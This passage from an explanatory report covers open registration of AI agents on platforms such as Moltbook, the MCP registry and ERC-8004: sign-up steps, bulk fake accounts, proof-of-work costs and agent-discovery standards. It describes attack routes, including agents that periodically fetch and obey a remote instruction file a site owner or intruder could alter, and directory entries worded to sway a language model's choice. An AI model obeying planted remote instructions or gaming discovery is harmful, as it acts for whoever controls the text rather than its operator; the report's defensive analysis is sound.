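# Open registration of AI agents on shared platforms: entry, discovery, abuse controls and risks

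## What an open agent platform is

An open agent platform is an online service where anyone can enrol an AI agent without asking for approval. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message, editing a file or calling another company's service. Most websites try to keep automated accounts out, but a few newer services invite them in through a public interface that a program can operate by itself, usually at little or no charge. Some are forums where agents post, and others are directories where one program can look up another.

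With open registration, the platform's operator learns very little about who signs up. A hundred new accounts may belong to a hundred people or to one person running a short script, and the sign-up requests can look the same in both cases.

### One agent joins one forum

Suppose a developer runs an agent on a spare computer at home to sort her mail and keep her calendar. She wants it to join Moltbook, a discussion forum where only agents may post, though humans can watch. She is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it. One operator may run many agents.

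The developer first sends her agent one line of text telling it to read a file on Moltbook's site and follow it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described this procedure in the forum's first week, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The file is an instruction file, which a platform publishes for agents to read and obey, and it contains ready-made commands. The agent uses one of them to ask Moltbook for an account. This takes one request and no proof of identity, according to *Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026). The agent then passes a link to the developer, who confirms by email and by a post on the social network X that the agent is hers.

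The agent also receives an API key. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a site accepts from programs, and the key is a secret string that the agent attaches to each request to show which account it is using. The key identifies only the account, so anyone who has it can post under the agent's name, including a person typing the commands by hand. According to Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, nobody could tell whether a given post came from an agent or from a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026).

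The developer's agent was let in under open registration, which means anyone can enrol an agent without prior review. Her post on X links the account to a profile there, but it doesn't involve any assessment of what the agent is or what it will do.

After an agent joins a platform, it has a profile that others can find. A registry is a searchable list of agents, or of services that agents can use. Moltbook has something like a registry as a by-product of running a forum, while other platforms offer only a registry.

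### Three systems

Most of the evidence on open registration comes from three systems that researchers studied in 2026. One of them, Moltbook, copies the design of Reddit. A new agent can post, comment, vote, follow other agents and create a topic-based community, called a "submolt".

The second is the public registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to tools such as a database or a calendar. A developer can publish an entry for an MCP server, a program that offers such tools, so that other people's software can find it and connect. The registry lists these servers, and the agents that use them need not appear in it.

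ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone who pays the network's transaction fee can register an agent, receive a numbered token that identifies it, and attach a link to a file that describes it. Others can then record feedback about the agent on the same ledger.

### Moltbook from its launch to Meta's purchase

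Matt Schlicht launched the forum Moltbook in late January 2026 (sources give the 27th or the 28th). He had directed an AI assistant to write the code. Moltbook grew out of OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had first published two months earlier. OpenClaw had several names, including Moltbot. It already had a large following when Moltbook appeared, so the forum could draw on thousands of people who had an agent running and were curious what else it could do.

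Moltbook's homepage counter showed 32,912 agents when Willison looked on 30 January. Fortune reported that it passed 1.6 million on 5 February. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 2.8 million within three weeks of the launch. Growth then nearly stopped, with the counter rising by fewer than 44,000 between 3 March and 6 June.

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying the forum but did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who attributed Meta's interest to the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". The quoted phrase emphasizes the registry and omits the conversations, which had drawn most of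 the public attention. Meta may expect businesses and individuals to have agents that must find one another, though one sentence to the press is weak evidence of a plan.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hired Steinberger a month earlier, according to the Associated Press story *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). He and the people behind the forum thus ended up at rival companies. OpenClaw, the agent program he created and the forum relied on, remained open source.

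Moltbook introduced new terms of service within days of the purchase. According to Digital Today, which cites a Business Insider report of 16 March, the main terms are that users are fully responsible for what their agents do, agents have no legal rights of their own, and users must be at least 13. The developer in the example would therefore be responsible under the contract for her agent's posts, even those she never saw.

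The site was still running in late 2026, but with much less activity. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracks it from its creation to 6 October. By the end of that period, the site was receiving roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. Weekly active agents had peaked near 124,000 during the launch and had since fallen by more than 90%. Only a few tens of agents a day were posting or commenting for the first time.

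### OpenClaw and the heartbeat

Moltbook depends on a feature of OpenClaw that activates an agent without a human message. Ordinary chatbots respond only when prompted, so a forum of them would have no new posts unless their owners kept prompting them.

OpenClaw runs permanently in the background on its user's own machine. Zerhoudi and colleagues divide it into a gateway, which manages connections to messaging apps and runs tools; skills, which are text files with instructions for the model on particular tasks; and the heartbeat, a timer that triggers a checklist of recurring tasks. Moltbook comes as a skill. Other text files shape the agent's character. One of them, SOUL.md, contains general principles. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes lines from it such as "have opinions" and "private things stay private".

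Operators can rewrite all of these files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the human creator in practice determines what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, though it notes that some operators give precise directions and others leave the model considerable freedom. A hostile post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what a language model does when left alone, because someone may have asked for it.

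With the Moltbook skill in place, one turn of the heartbeat goes like this:

1. The timer fires. OpenClaw's default interval is 30 minutes, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), and the program then prompts the model to read a local checklist, HEARTBEAT.md.
2. The checklist contains an entry that the agent added when it installed the skill. If enough time has passed since the last visit to Moltbook, the entry directs the agent to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server.
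3. The agent works through the downloaded file. It checks the feed, perhaps comments on a post and perhaps writes one of its own.
4. The agent notes the time of the visit. If nothing needs the operator's attention, it returns a fixed code that OpenClaw hides, and the operator sees no message.

Two intervals affect how often an agent visits Moltbook, though accounts often give only one. OpenClaw's timer sets how often the agent wakes, and the checklist entry determines whether it visits the forum when it does. In the version of the entry that Willison copied on 30 January, the interval between visits was four hours or more. In the version in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, it is 30 minutes. For an agent that never misses a turn, the change raises the number of visits from six a day to 48.

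The four-hour heartbeat is a default, and real agents follow it loosely. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that the four-hour rhythm did not show up reliably in posting patterns. This is unsurprising, since home computers go to sleep and operators can prompt an agent or change its schedule at any time. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on a 20-minute schedule and wrote their own seven-step checklist.

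If operators keep the default, the platform gains an unusual degree of control over their agents. The second file sits on Moltbook's server, so the site's owner can edit it once and change what every such agent does on its next visit, without any operator's approval. A human forum can only ask its members to behave differently. Willison warned that an agent that will "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours" is only as safe as the site it fetches them from, because a dishonest owner or an intruder could put anything in the file.

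### Registered agents, active agents and people

Reports of Moltbook's size use three different numbers. The homepage shows the number of registered agent accounts. Researchers who download the forum's contents count agents that have posted or commented. The third number is how many human operators are behind the accounts, which outsiders know only because Wiz's researchers accessed a database the site had left exposed.

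| What the number counts | Figure | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 2,852,409 | 3 March | *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* |
| Agents that had published a post | 120,811 | 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Agents that had posted or commented | 184,909 | 6 October | De Marzo and colleagues |
| Human owners | about 17,000 | early February | Fortune |

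The two March figures are the best pair to compare because they are only six days apart, and they imply that about 4% of registered agents had ever published a post. De Marzo and colleagues put the active share higher, at 12%, but they divide a count of active agents that runs to October by the 1.5 million accounts that existed in early February. Dividing the same count by the 2,895,874 registered agents shown on Moltbook's homepage in June gives a little over 6%. Their count is probably somewhat low, because their software caught only about 85% of new posts from June onward. Even with any reasonable correction, the great majority of accounts never published anything.

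Most of the forum's "active" agents do not appear to stay active. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had stopped by the end of their 40 days of data. They counted an agent as stopped after two days of silence, so an agent that visited once a week would usually be counted as stopped. The eight-month decline that De Marzo and colleagues measured supports the same conclusion and does not depend on that cutoff.

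The owner count is the oldest figure in the table, and nobody has published a newer one, so dividing a later agent total by it gives a meaningless ratio. In June the homepage also listed 206,839 "human-verified" agents. These are accounts that a human has vouched for, and one human can vouch for several, so the figure is not a count of people.

All of these agent counts are counts of accounts, and some accounts may not use a language model at all. The busiest long-lasting account in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between consecutive actions. That is too short for a model to read a post and compose a reply. A script might have sent text that a model wrote in advance, or it might have run without a model, and it is impossible to tell which from the timing.

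### What "low cost" covers

Joining an open platform involves several costs that arise at different times, and calling it cheap to join lumps them together. The first is the fee for an entry. Moltbook and the MCP registry charge nothing, and ERC-8004 requires only the blockchain's transaction fee.

A developer who already runs OpenClaw can join Moltbook by sending the agent one message and completing a brief confirmation. Installing OpenClaw is harder, and Willison remarked on the friction involved, but it only has to be done once. An operator can create a second agent by copying the first one's files, and one who wants only accounts can skip the agent and send the registration requests from a script.

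The last cost, running the model, is ongoing. At every heartbeat, the model reads a checklist and usually some of the forum's feed, then writes a response. The operator pays by the amount of text, through a subscription, or in hardware and electricity if the model runs at home. The weekly bill is roughly the number of visits times the cost of a visit. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the 20-minute schedule produced about 400 sessions per agent in a week. At an illustrative one cent per session, each agent would cost $4 a week and a thousand agents would cost $4,000. On the original four-hour schedule, an agent would make 42 visits a week and cost 42 cents.

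Only the last of these costs could deter someone who wants many accounts, and it is also the easiest to avoid. A registered agent that never runs costs nothing to keep, which may be partly why Moltbook has so many of them. A script that pastes the same advertisement into every thread doesn't need a model either. Operators pay the full cost when their agents, like the developer's in the example, read what others wrote before answering.

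## How an agent registers and what entry costs

To register on Moltbook, a program creates an account, which a person can then claim. The account exists before any human has confirmed anything about it.

### Creating and claiming an account on Moltbook

The developer's agent joined in four steps: an account request, the return of an API key and a claim link, an email confirmation, and a post on X. The link contains a secret claim code. According to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), the post usually begins "I'm claiming my AI agent".

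The registration request proves only that someone can send one, and the key proves only that later posts came from someone who holds it. Confirming an email address shows that the operator can read that inbox. Posting on X shows that she controls that account on the day of the claim, though she may also control others. None of these steps connects the X account to the machine where the agent runs.

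The post on X is still the most informative step, since it can lead to a profile with a history. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* used it to compare agents with their owners. By 2 February, 20,894 agents had published a post on the forum, and the researchers retrieved at least one tweet from the linked X account for 15,552 of them. For 4,802 of those, every retrieved tweet was a claim post. Some owners may have opened an X account just to claim an agent. Others may have claimed several agents in a row, which could fill the sample of only about five tweets per agent.

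Gizmodo, citing the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, reported that operators had verified just over 16,000 of some 1.5 million Moltbook accounts, or about 1%. Chen and colleagues describe the link to a human as optional. The number of agents that posted supports this, since it exceeds the number of verified accounts by several thousand. If both figures are right, some agents posted without being claimed by a human. By June, Moltbook's homepage listed about 7% of accounts as human-verified.

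The low number of claims also weakens the well-known figure of 88 agents per person on the forum. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's report on the exposed database, reached that figure by dividing 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners. But with only 16,000 verified accounts, those owners seem to have about one confirmed agent each. Unless the database tied unclaimed accounts to owners in some other way, it did not show who had made the remaining 1.47 million or so. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* attributes the dormant accounts to a site that created an agent whenever a human signed up, but 17,000 sign-ups can explain only a small fraction of them. Wiz found no rate limit on registration, so a few people with short scripts could have made the rest.

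### Whether the account holder is an AI

None of the four steps tests for a language model, and the claim provides evidence only about the human. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 175,036 agents up to 29 March, could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a human, or a human at a keyboard.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to infer from the timing of posts whether agents act on their own or are prompted by people. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should leave uneven ones. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours have the same average but give a value well above 1. Among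 the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li read the 15.3% who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% who scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

Moltbook was forced offline for 44 hours at the start of February and reset every key, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits Li's reading, but it may show only that attentive operators reconnected first. Li's other signals, such as promotional wording, had no significant association with timing.

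A more basic problem is that posting rhythm doesn't reliably identify AI. A plain script on a timer posts with perfect regularity and would count as autonomous. A language model that runs every four hours but usually posts nothing would look irregular, even with no human involved. The 15.3% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of accounts that were AI agents, though the irregular majority is some evidence that people intervened often.

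A platform could instead test at registration whether a newcomer uses a model. AgentBoard, a site where agents pick up tasks, has a registration step that resembles such a test. The newcomer must compute a hash, a fixed-length number that a standard function derives from any input. It must also write at least 50 characters on what agent-to-agent protocols make possible and list up to ten tasks it can do. A ten-line script can compute the hash and paste in the same two texts every time.

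*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes a harder challenge, designed at Nankai University. The platform's software picks random facts, writes them into a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, and asks a question that requires understanding the report. The software already has the answer because it picked the facts. Eight language models got 96.5% of the answers right, and the weakest scored 85%. Two simple text-matching scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models used 1,647 tokens (words or parts of words) per challenge on average, and the typical response time ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds depending on the model.

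If a platform allows unlimited attempts with fresh questions, the better script, with its 21% pass rate, needs about five tries on average to get in, and each try takes three milliseconds. To prevent this, the platform would have to cap attempts or discard the easy questions, and Xu and Li suggest discarding them. It would also have to keep its templates secret and replace them periodically.

Even a sound challenge shows only that a model, or a patient human, produced that one answer. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model to get in and a script for everything afterwards. Repeating the challenge would make this harder, but every honest agent would also have to answer again. Their other method, which recognises agents by how they behave in a web browser, labelled 95.8% of test visits correctly on average. It relies heavily on page events such as clicks and scrolling, which agents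 don't produce when they send requests directly to Moltbook's interface.

### What other platforms require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry requires publishers to prove that they control the names they use. Each entry's name starts with a prefix that belongs to one account or web domain. According to the current MCP documentation, a publisher can log in through GitHub, a code-hosting site, to get a prefix containing her username. To use a domain instead, she generates a pair of matching keys and publishes one in the domain's DNS record (its entry in the internet's address system) or in a file on its website. She then signs her login with the other key, which she keeps secret, and the registry checks the signature against the published key.

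The maintainers now allow only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under its name. Before the change, any member could have overwritten the organisation's entries.

The registry checks only the name. It does not confirm that the publisher controls the server address she lists, according to the Model Context Protocol publishing tutorial. It leaves code scanning to the sites that host the software and to marketplaces that reuse the list, according to the Model Context Protocol overview. A publisher can add a second server under her own prefix for free, but anyone can see that both entries share a publisher. She needs another GitHub account or domain to appear as two publishers.

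Registering an agent under ERC-8004 requires a payment but not a description. Ethereum's text of the standard includes a command that registers an agent without one, so a person can buy a numbered identity and describe the agent later or never. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined registrations up to 13 May and found no link to a descriptive file for 53% of agents on Ethereum, 37% on the Base blockchain and 9% on BNB Smart Chain.

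The network charges its fee per transaction, and one transaction can register many agents, so people who register in bulk pay the fixed part of the fee only once per batch. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half of the total there. The average batch held 35 agents and the largest held 182. Xiong and colleagues suggest that higher fees may have slowed registration on Ethereum, which had the fewest agents of the three chains, but their data cannot establish the cause. Any such effect would have been weakest for people who registered in bulk.

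Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy and sell services, lets an agent register for free by sending one request that contains a name, according to its instructions for agents. Only operators who want to sell must post a bond, a sum the marketplace holds as security. Sellers in good standing can reduce the bond after 30 days, and they get all of it back only when they have no paid listings left. An honest seller therefore gives up the use of the money only temporarily.

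Harper, in *Bulletin live*, describes a much smaller message board, Bulletin, which stores no passwords or secret keys. A newcomer generates a key pair, solves a computational puzzle and sends the board only the public key. The newcomer then signs each post with the private key, and the board checks the signature. New keys start on probation, and their status is visible on every post. An intruder who copied Bulletin's database would find nothing to log in with, whereas Moltbook's exposed database contained 1.5 million working API keys. Harper acknowledges that the board cannot determine whether a person or a program holds a key.

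Another option is to make registrations expire. *Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (ARDP)* (Pioli, 2026), a draft internet standard that has since expired, proposed that agents sign a fresh proof of control at every renewal. With the draft's example settings, an agent would renew about every two and a half minutes. Owners would have to keep renewing even idle registrations, and keeping 1.5 million of them alive would take roughly 10,000 requests a second. The draft leaves open who issues identities, so it would not stop one party from obtaining many.

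A closed registry avoids most of these problems but gives up open entry. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (2025) describes a design in which an administrator registers each agent by hand and lists the tools it may use. The administrator's decision is the main check. This suits a company that runs its own agents but excludes a developer running an agent on a spare computer.

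| Entry rule | What the newcomer proves | Cost of one more account | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, request only | Can send a web request | Practically nothing | Almost nobody |
| Moltbook, with claim | Controls an inbox and an X account | A few minutes | People without an X account |
| MCP registry | Controls a GitHub account or a domain | Nothing under the same name; a new account or domain for a new name | People with neither, and publishers of private servers |
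| ERC-8004 | Can pay from a blockchain wallet | A transaction fee, lower per agent in a batch | People without cryptocurrency |
| Agoragentic, to join | Can send a web request | Practically nothing | Almost nobody |
| Agoragentic, to sell | Can post a bond | Use of the money while listings are live | Sellers without spare funds |
| Bulletin | Holds a key and has solved the puzzle | About a second of computing | People who can't run a command-line program |
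| Closed registry | Has an administrator's approval | The administrator's time | Outsiders |

None of the rules in the table establishes that the newcomer is an AI or provides proof of personhood, which is evidence that a distinct human is behind the account.

### Bulletin's proof of work in figures

Bulletin's puzzle is a proof of work, a problem that takes far more computing to solve than to check. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in the early 1990s to discourage junk email by making senders do a computation for each message. Xu and Li list it among the precursors of their test.

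In the usual form of the puzzle, the server sends a random string, and the newcomer's computer appends a number to it and computes the hash. If the hash, written in binary, starts with enough zeros, the puzzle is solved. Otherwise the computer changes the number and tries again. With a sound hash function, there is no known method faster than trial and error, but the server can check the answer with a single computation.

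Bulletin asks for 20 bits. Each of the first 20 digits is zero with probability one half, so a single try succeeds with probability

1 / 2²⁰ = 1 / 1,048,576

and the average number of tries is about 1.05 million. Suppose an ordinary processor makes a million tries a second. It then needs about one second per account, sometimes less and sometimes two or three. Over many accounts the luck evens out. To create 1.5 million accounts, the number Moltbook had in early February, one such processor would need about 1.57 million seconds, or 18 days. Twenty-four of them would need 18 hours.

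At an assumed rental price of five cents per processor-hour, the whole job costs about $22. One account costs roughly 0.0015 cents, far less than the one cent assumed earlier for one session of a working agent. Harper concedes that the puzzle "does not resist a funded adversary", and on these figures little funding is needed. A language challenge like Xu and Li's would cost more. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, 1.5 million challenges would cost about $2,500.

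A 20-bit puzzle may still deter pranksters, who make no money from flooding a board and may not bother to rent computers or wait 18 days. A business compares the cost with what the accounts will earn. If a spammer expects to earn a tenth of a cent from each account, 1.5 million accounts are worth $1,500, and solving the puzzles costs very little by comparison.

A platform can respond by raising the difficulty, and each extra bit doubles the work. At 30 bits, one account takes the same processor about 18 minutes and costs 1.5 cents, so 1.5 million accounts cost about $22,000. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per account gives up, but one who expects to earn two cents still makes a profit.

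The increase would affect small developers before it affected that second spammer. Someone whose agent runs on an old laptop or a cheap single-board computer, perhaps ten times slower than the assumed processor, would wait three hours for one account with the 30-bit puzzle. An attacker with a graphics card, which can compute ordinary hashes at a billion tries a second or more, would wait about a second, as long as the ordinary processor takes to solve the 20-bit puzzle. Three hours is tolerable as a one-off delay, but a teacher who wants each of 30 students to register a test agent, or a developer who keeps deleting and recreating one, would face it with every registration.

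Fees have the same weakness. A later version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counts 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. In some places many addresses had registered one agent each, and in others a few addresses had registered dozens. The survey describes registration fees as ineffective against owners who register dozens of agents. That seems too strong if the fee applies to each agent, since those owners would pay it dozens of times. However, they had already paid transaction fees dozens of times and kept registering.

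### The case for low barriers

Platforms accept these weaknesses partly because low barriers let people try things before anyone knows what they are for. The developer who connected her mail-sorting agent to Moltbook had no business plan for it, and an application form or a $50 deposit would probably have stopped her. Despite its findings, Wiz treats the missing checks as a sign that the field is young and builders are still working out what an agent's identity should mean. That is a fair explanation for the missing identity checks, but a weaker excuse for allowing unlimited sign-ups, which ordinary websites have restricted for years.

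Researchers have also benefited. A 2023 Stanford experiment placed 25 simulated characters in a sandbox, whereas De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook over eight months. They call this an unprecedented view of how such agents behave together. Zerhoudi and colleagues gathered their data through the public interface and released it, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* also has a public dataset.

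Most of this work depended on anyone being able to read the posts, though, and a platform can allow that while vetting who may post. Open registration matters more directly to researchers who want to place their own agents on a live forum. It also made the population large, but left it unclear how much of that population consists of AI agents.

The competition argument for open registration concerns who can refuse an agent entry. Ethereum's standard is meant for agents from different organisations that deal with each other without prior trust, and it gives each one an identifier that no single company can withdraw. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, has proposed a common format for lists of agents and bots. Anyone could write a list and others could import it, so a website could choose whose list to rely on. The MCP registry accepts both open- and closed-source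 servers and leaves selection to others. By contrast, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers who want a place in the company's own directory to publish in the MCP registry first and then email to ask for inclusion. A newcomer whom GitHub turns down can still appear in the MCP registry, and a rival directory can copy the entry from there.

*Web3 x AI Agents* objects that other agents learn almost nothing from a free entry, and it recommends making identities verifiably expensive, for instance with bonds. The two positions conflict less if the requirements apply to particular actions. Agoragentic lets anyone join and asks only sellers for a bond. Xu and Li would reserve their challenge mainly for operations that change something on the service, use up a scarce resource or affect other users. Under either rule, the developer could register her agent and let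 it look around for free, and she would first face a bond or a challenge when it tried to sell something or do something that affected others.

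## How outside systems find a registered agent

While sorting the developer's mail, her agent finds a reminder from a garage that her car is due for inspection. The garage has its own booking agent. The two agents have never interacted, but hers can see the domain in the sender's address, hillgarage.example. It needs only that domain to reach the booking agent if the garage has published a discovery file, a machine-readable file at a known web address that describes what an agent or service does and how to call it.

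### One lookup from start to finish

The agent card is the discovery file with the most backing. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing a task from one agent to another. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The project froze version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how a lookup works under that version. The garage's lookup would go as follows.

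The developer's agent acts as the client, the program that looks for a service and calls it. It adds the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json` to the domain and requests the file. It needs no login, because the garage wants strangers to read the card. The card below is invented, and its addresses omit the https prefix.

```json
{
  "name": "Hill Garage Bookings",
  "description": "Books inspections and repairs at Hill Garage.",
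  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "api.hillgarage.example/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
    {"url": "api.hillgarage.example/rest",
     "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "book-inspection", "name": "Book an inspection",
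     "description": "Finds a free slot and reserves it.",
     "tags": ["car", "booking"]}
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerKey": {"apiKeySecurityScheme":
      {"location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key"}}
  }
}
```

The client's language model compares the job with the `name`, the `description` and the `skills` list, where each skill has an identifier, a short explanation and tags. Booking an inspection is on the list, so the client goes on to `supportedInterfaces`. Each entry there gives an address, a message format (`protocolBinding`) and an A2A version. The garage lists its preferred entry first. The client uses the first entry it can handle and gives up if there is none.

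`version` is the garage's own version number for its agent. `capabilities` lists optional features, and here it shows that the agent won't send partial results while it works. The input and output mode fields give the formats the agent accepts and returns, here plain text. `securitySchemes` gives the sign-in method. In this example, the client must put an API key in a header (a labelled line sent with the request) called `X-API-Key`. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists every field except `securitySchemes` as mandatory.

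The card specifies where the key goes but does not include one. If the developer already has an account with the garage, her agent can use that account's key. If not, the lookup stops until somebody opens an account.

Once it has a key, the client sends the booking request to the first address, with a header that names version 1.0. Without that header, the garage's server would treat the request as version 0.3. The booking agent either replies straight away or returns a task with an identifier. If it returns a task, the client follows it until it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

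Few companies publish a card. For *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026) requested the file in July 2026 from every host in the APIs.io catalogue, a directory of companies' programming interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, only 65 providers served one, or about 0.3%. Fifteen of the 65 still used an address that A2A had abandoned a year earlier and that clients following the current version don't check. The catalogue covers firms that already offer interfaces to programs, so an ordinary garage is presumably even less likely to have a card.

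Some of the cards Lane found point to MCP servers rather than A2A agents. Lane concludes that companies want a standard way to describe themselves to agents and care less about the protocol behind it.

### When the client has no domain to start from

A fixed address helps only a client that already knows whose card to request. If the developer asked for a good garage nearby, her agent would need something to search.

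The most direct way for outside systems to find an agent is through a central registry. The MCP registry offers its list to other programs, and each record holds a name, a description of at most 100 characters, and the place to download the server or connect to it. A2A has no official registry. The 2025 version of the A2A Project's *Agent discovery* page mentions registries as an option but doesn't define their interface. An independent site, the A2A Registry, lists agents and regularly checks that they respond, but Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* that people have to browse it by hand.

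On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Boston (2025) argued against central registries that store complete agent cards. Such a registry becomes responsible for everything in the cards, and keeping malicious entries out takes constant work, as the software registry npm shows. Boston proposed that registries hold only pointers to the owners' own files, which would be the authoritative versions. This would keep responsibility with the owners, but a registry couldn't search by skill until it had fetched the cards, and its copies could then go out of date.

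An organisation with several agents can list them in a catalogue file on its own domain. A2A now accepts an existing format for this, `api-catalog`, in which each entry links to one agent's card. Agent Finder (2026) proposes a richer file, `ai-catalog.json`, that can mix A2A agents, MCP servers and other items. Publishers can add a few sample requests, such as "find me a flight booking agent". Search services would collect these files and score each entry from 0 to 100 on how well it fits a query. The proposal warns that the score measures relevance and must not be used as a safety rating. Publishers can tune their entries to score well, since they write the text that the search service compares with the query.

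Directory servers clear out entries that nobody maintains by letting registrations expire. In *Agent Directory* (Jimenez, 2026), a registration lasts 24 hours by default. The agent renews it with an empty request, and the server must delete it if the time runs out. ARDP, the expired draft, used the same approach with renewals every few minutes. *Agent Directory*'s default policy also lets anyone claim a name that is not currently active, so an agent on a home computer that sleeps through the weekend could come back on Monday to find that somebody else has its name.

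The domain name system (DNS) can also hold the first pointer. *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) would have the garage publish a short text record at `_agent.hillgarage.example` with the agent's address, its protocol and a hint about signing in. *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (Agent Community, 2026) points out that this works even for an owner with no web server, though Agent Community maintains AID and has an interest in the argument. Two other proposals, DNS-AID and DN-ANR, use a more elaborate type of record. All three still need a domain to start from.

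Most of these routes are not standards yet, and several are individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

| Route | Where the client looks | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | A fixed path on the agent's domain | Released specification, version 1.0 |
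| `api-catalog` | A fixed path on the organisation's domain | Published by the IETF as RFC 9727, for programming interfaces in general |
| MCP registry | One central service | In use; officially still a preview in April |
| Agent Finder catalogue | A fixed path, or a search service | Draft proposal, version 0.4.2 |
| Agent Directory | A directory server | Individual draft with a prototype; version 01 lapsed on 9 November |
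| AID, DNS-AID, DN-ANR | A DNS record | Individual drafts |

A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, in August 2026. The foundation has announced a common card format for the two protocols, but in July Jimenez and colleagues found no published specification for it.

The IETF now has a working group on discovery. The approved version of its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (IETF, 2026), is dated 22 October and concentrates on how a client learns the public properties of an AI resource before using it. Comments on the August draft (IETF, 2026) show that it left out stable identifiers for agents and most of trust management. Even this scope may be ambitious. At the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, Jonathan Rosenberg called internet-wide discovery "unsolvable" and wanted the group to limit its work to discovery within single organisations. Web search is a weak counterexample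 because the person searching still decides which results to believe, and an agent would have to make that judgement itself.

### What a card proves and what it only asserts

When the developer's agent fetches the garage's card over an encrypted connection, the domain's certificate shows that the file came from a server authorised for hillgarage.example. Lane calls a published card "impossible to fake" for roughly this reason. That is a fair claim about the card's origin but not about the service it offers, because anyone who owns a domain can publish a card offering car inspections.

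Version 1.0 also lets the owner sign the card, though signing is optional according to the vendor article *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. This matters most when the client gets its copy from somewhere other than the owner's site. The software framework documented in AG2's *Card signing* can check cards from registries and saved files as well as freshly fetched ones. It accepts a card if at least one of its signatures is valid.

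AID has an optional key check much like the MCP registry's domain login, except that the agent itself has to pass it. Agent Community says that passing the check doesn't establish legal authority or a good reputation. Signed requests and name certificates can tie an agent more firmly to an operator, but they don't test the agent's work either.

The skills, the description and any claim about quality or safety are assertions by the owner. A2A is designed to hide the other agent's tools, model and plans, so the client can't examine how the garage's agent makes bookings before requesting one. Ghumare compares a skill's example requests to product copy.

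Jimenez describes two ways to abuse a directory entry. A registrant can word it so that a language model favours its agent, or can list another party's address as its own. The suggested defence is to fetch the agent's own description from the listed address and compare it with the entry. This should expose a registrant who lists someone else's address, because the real owner's description won't match. It won't catch an owner who publishes the same false description in both places.

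### Dead endpoints

The most visible failure is a registry entry that doesn't lead to a working server. To measure how often this happens, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active entries for servers that users download from npm and run locally. Afsar tried to start each server once, without credentials or repairs.

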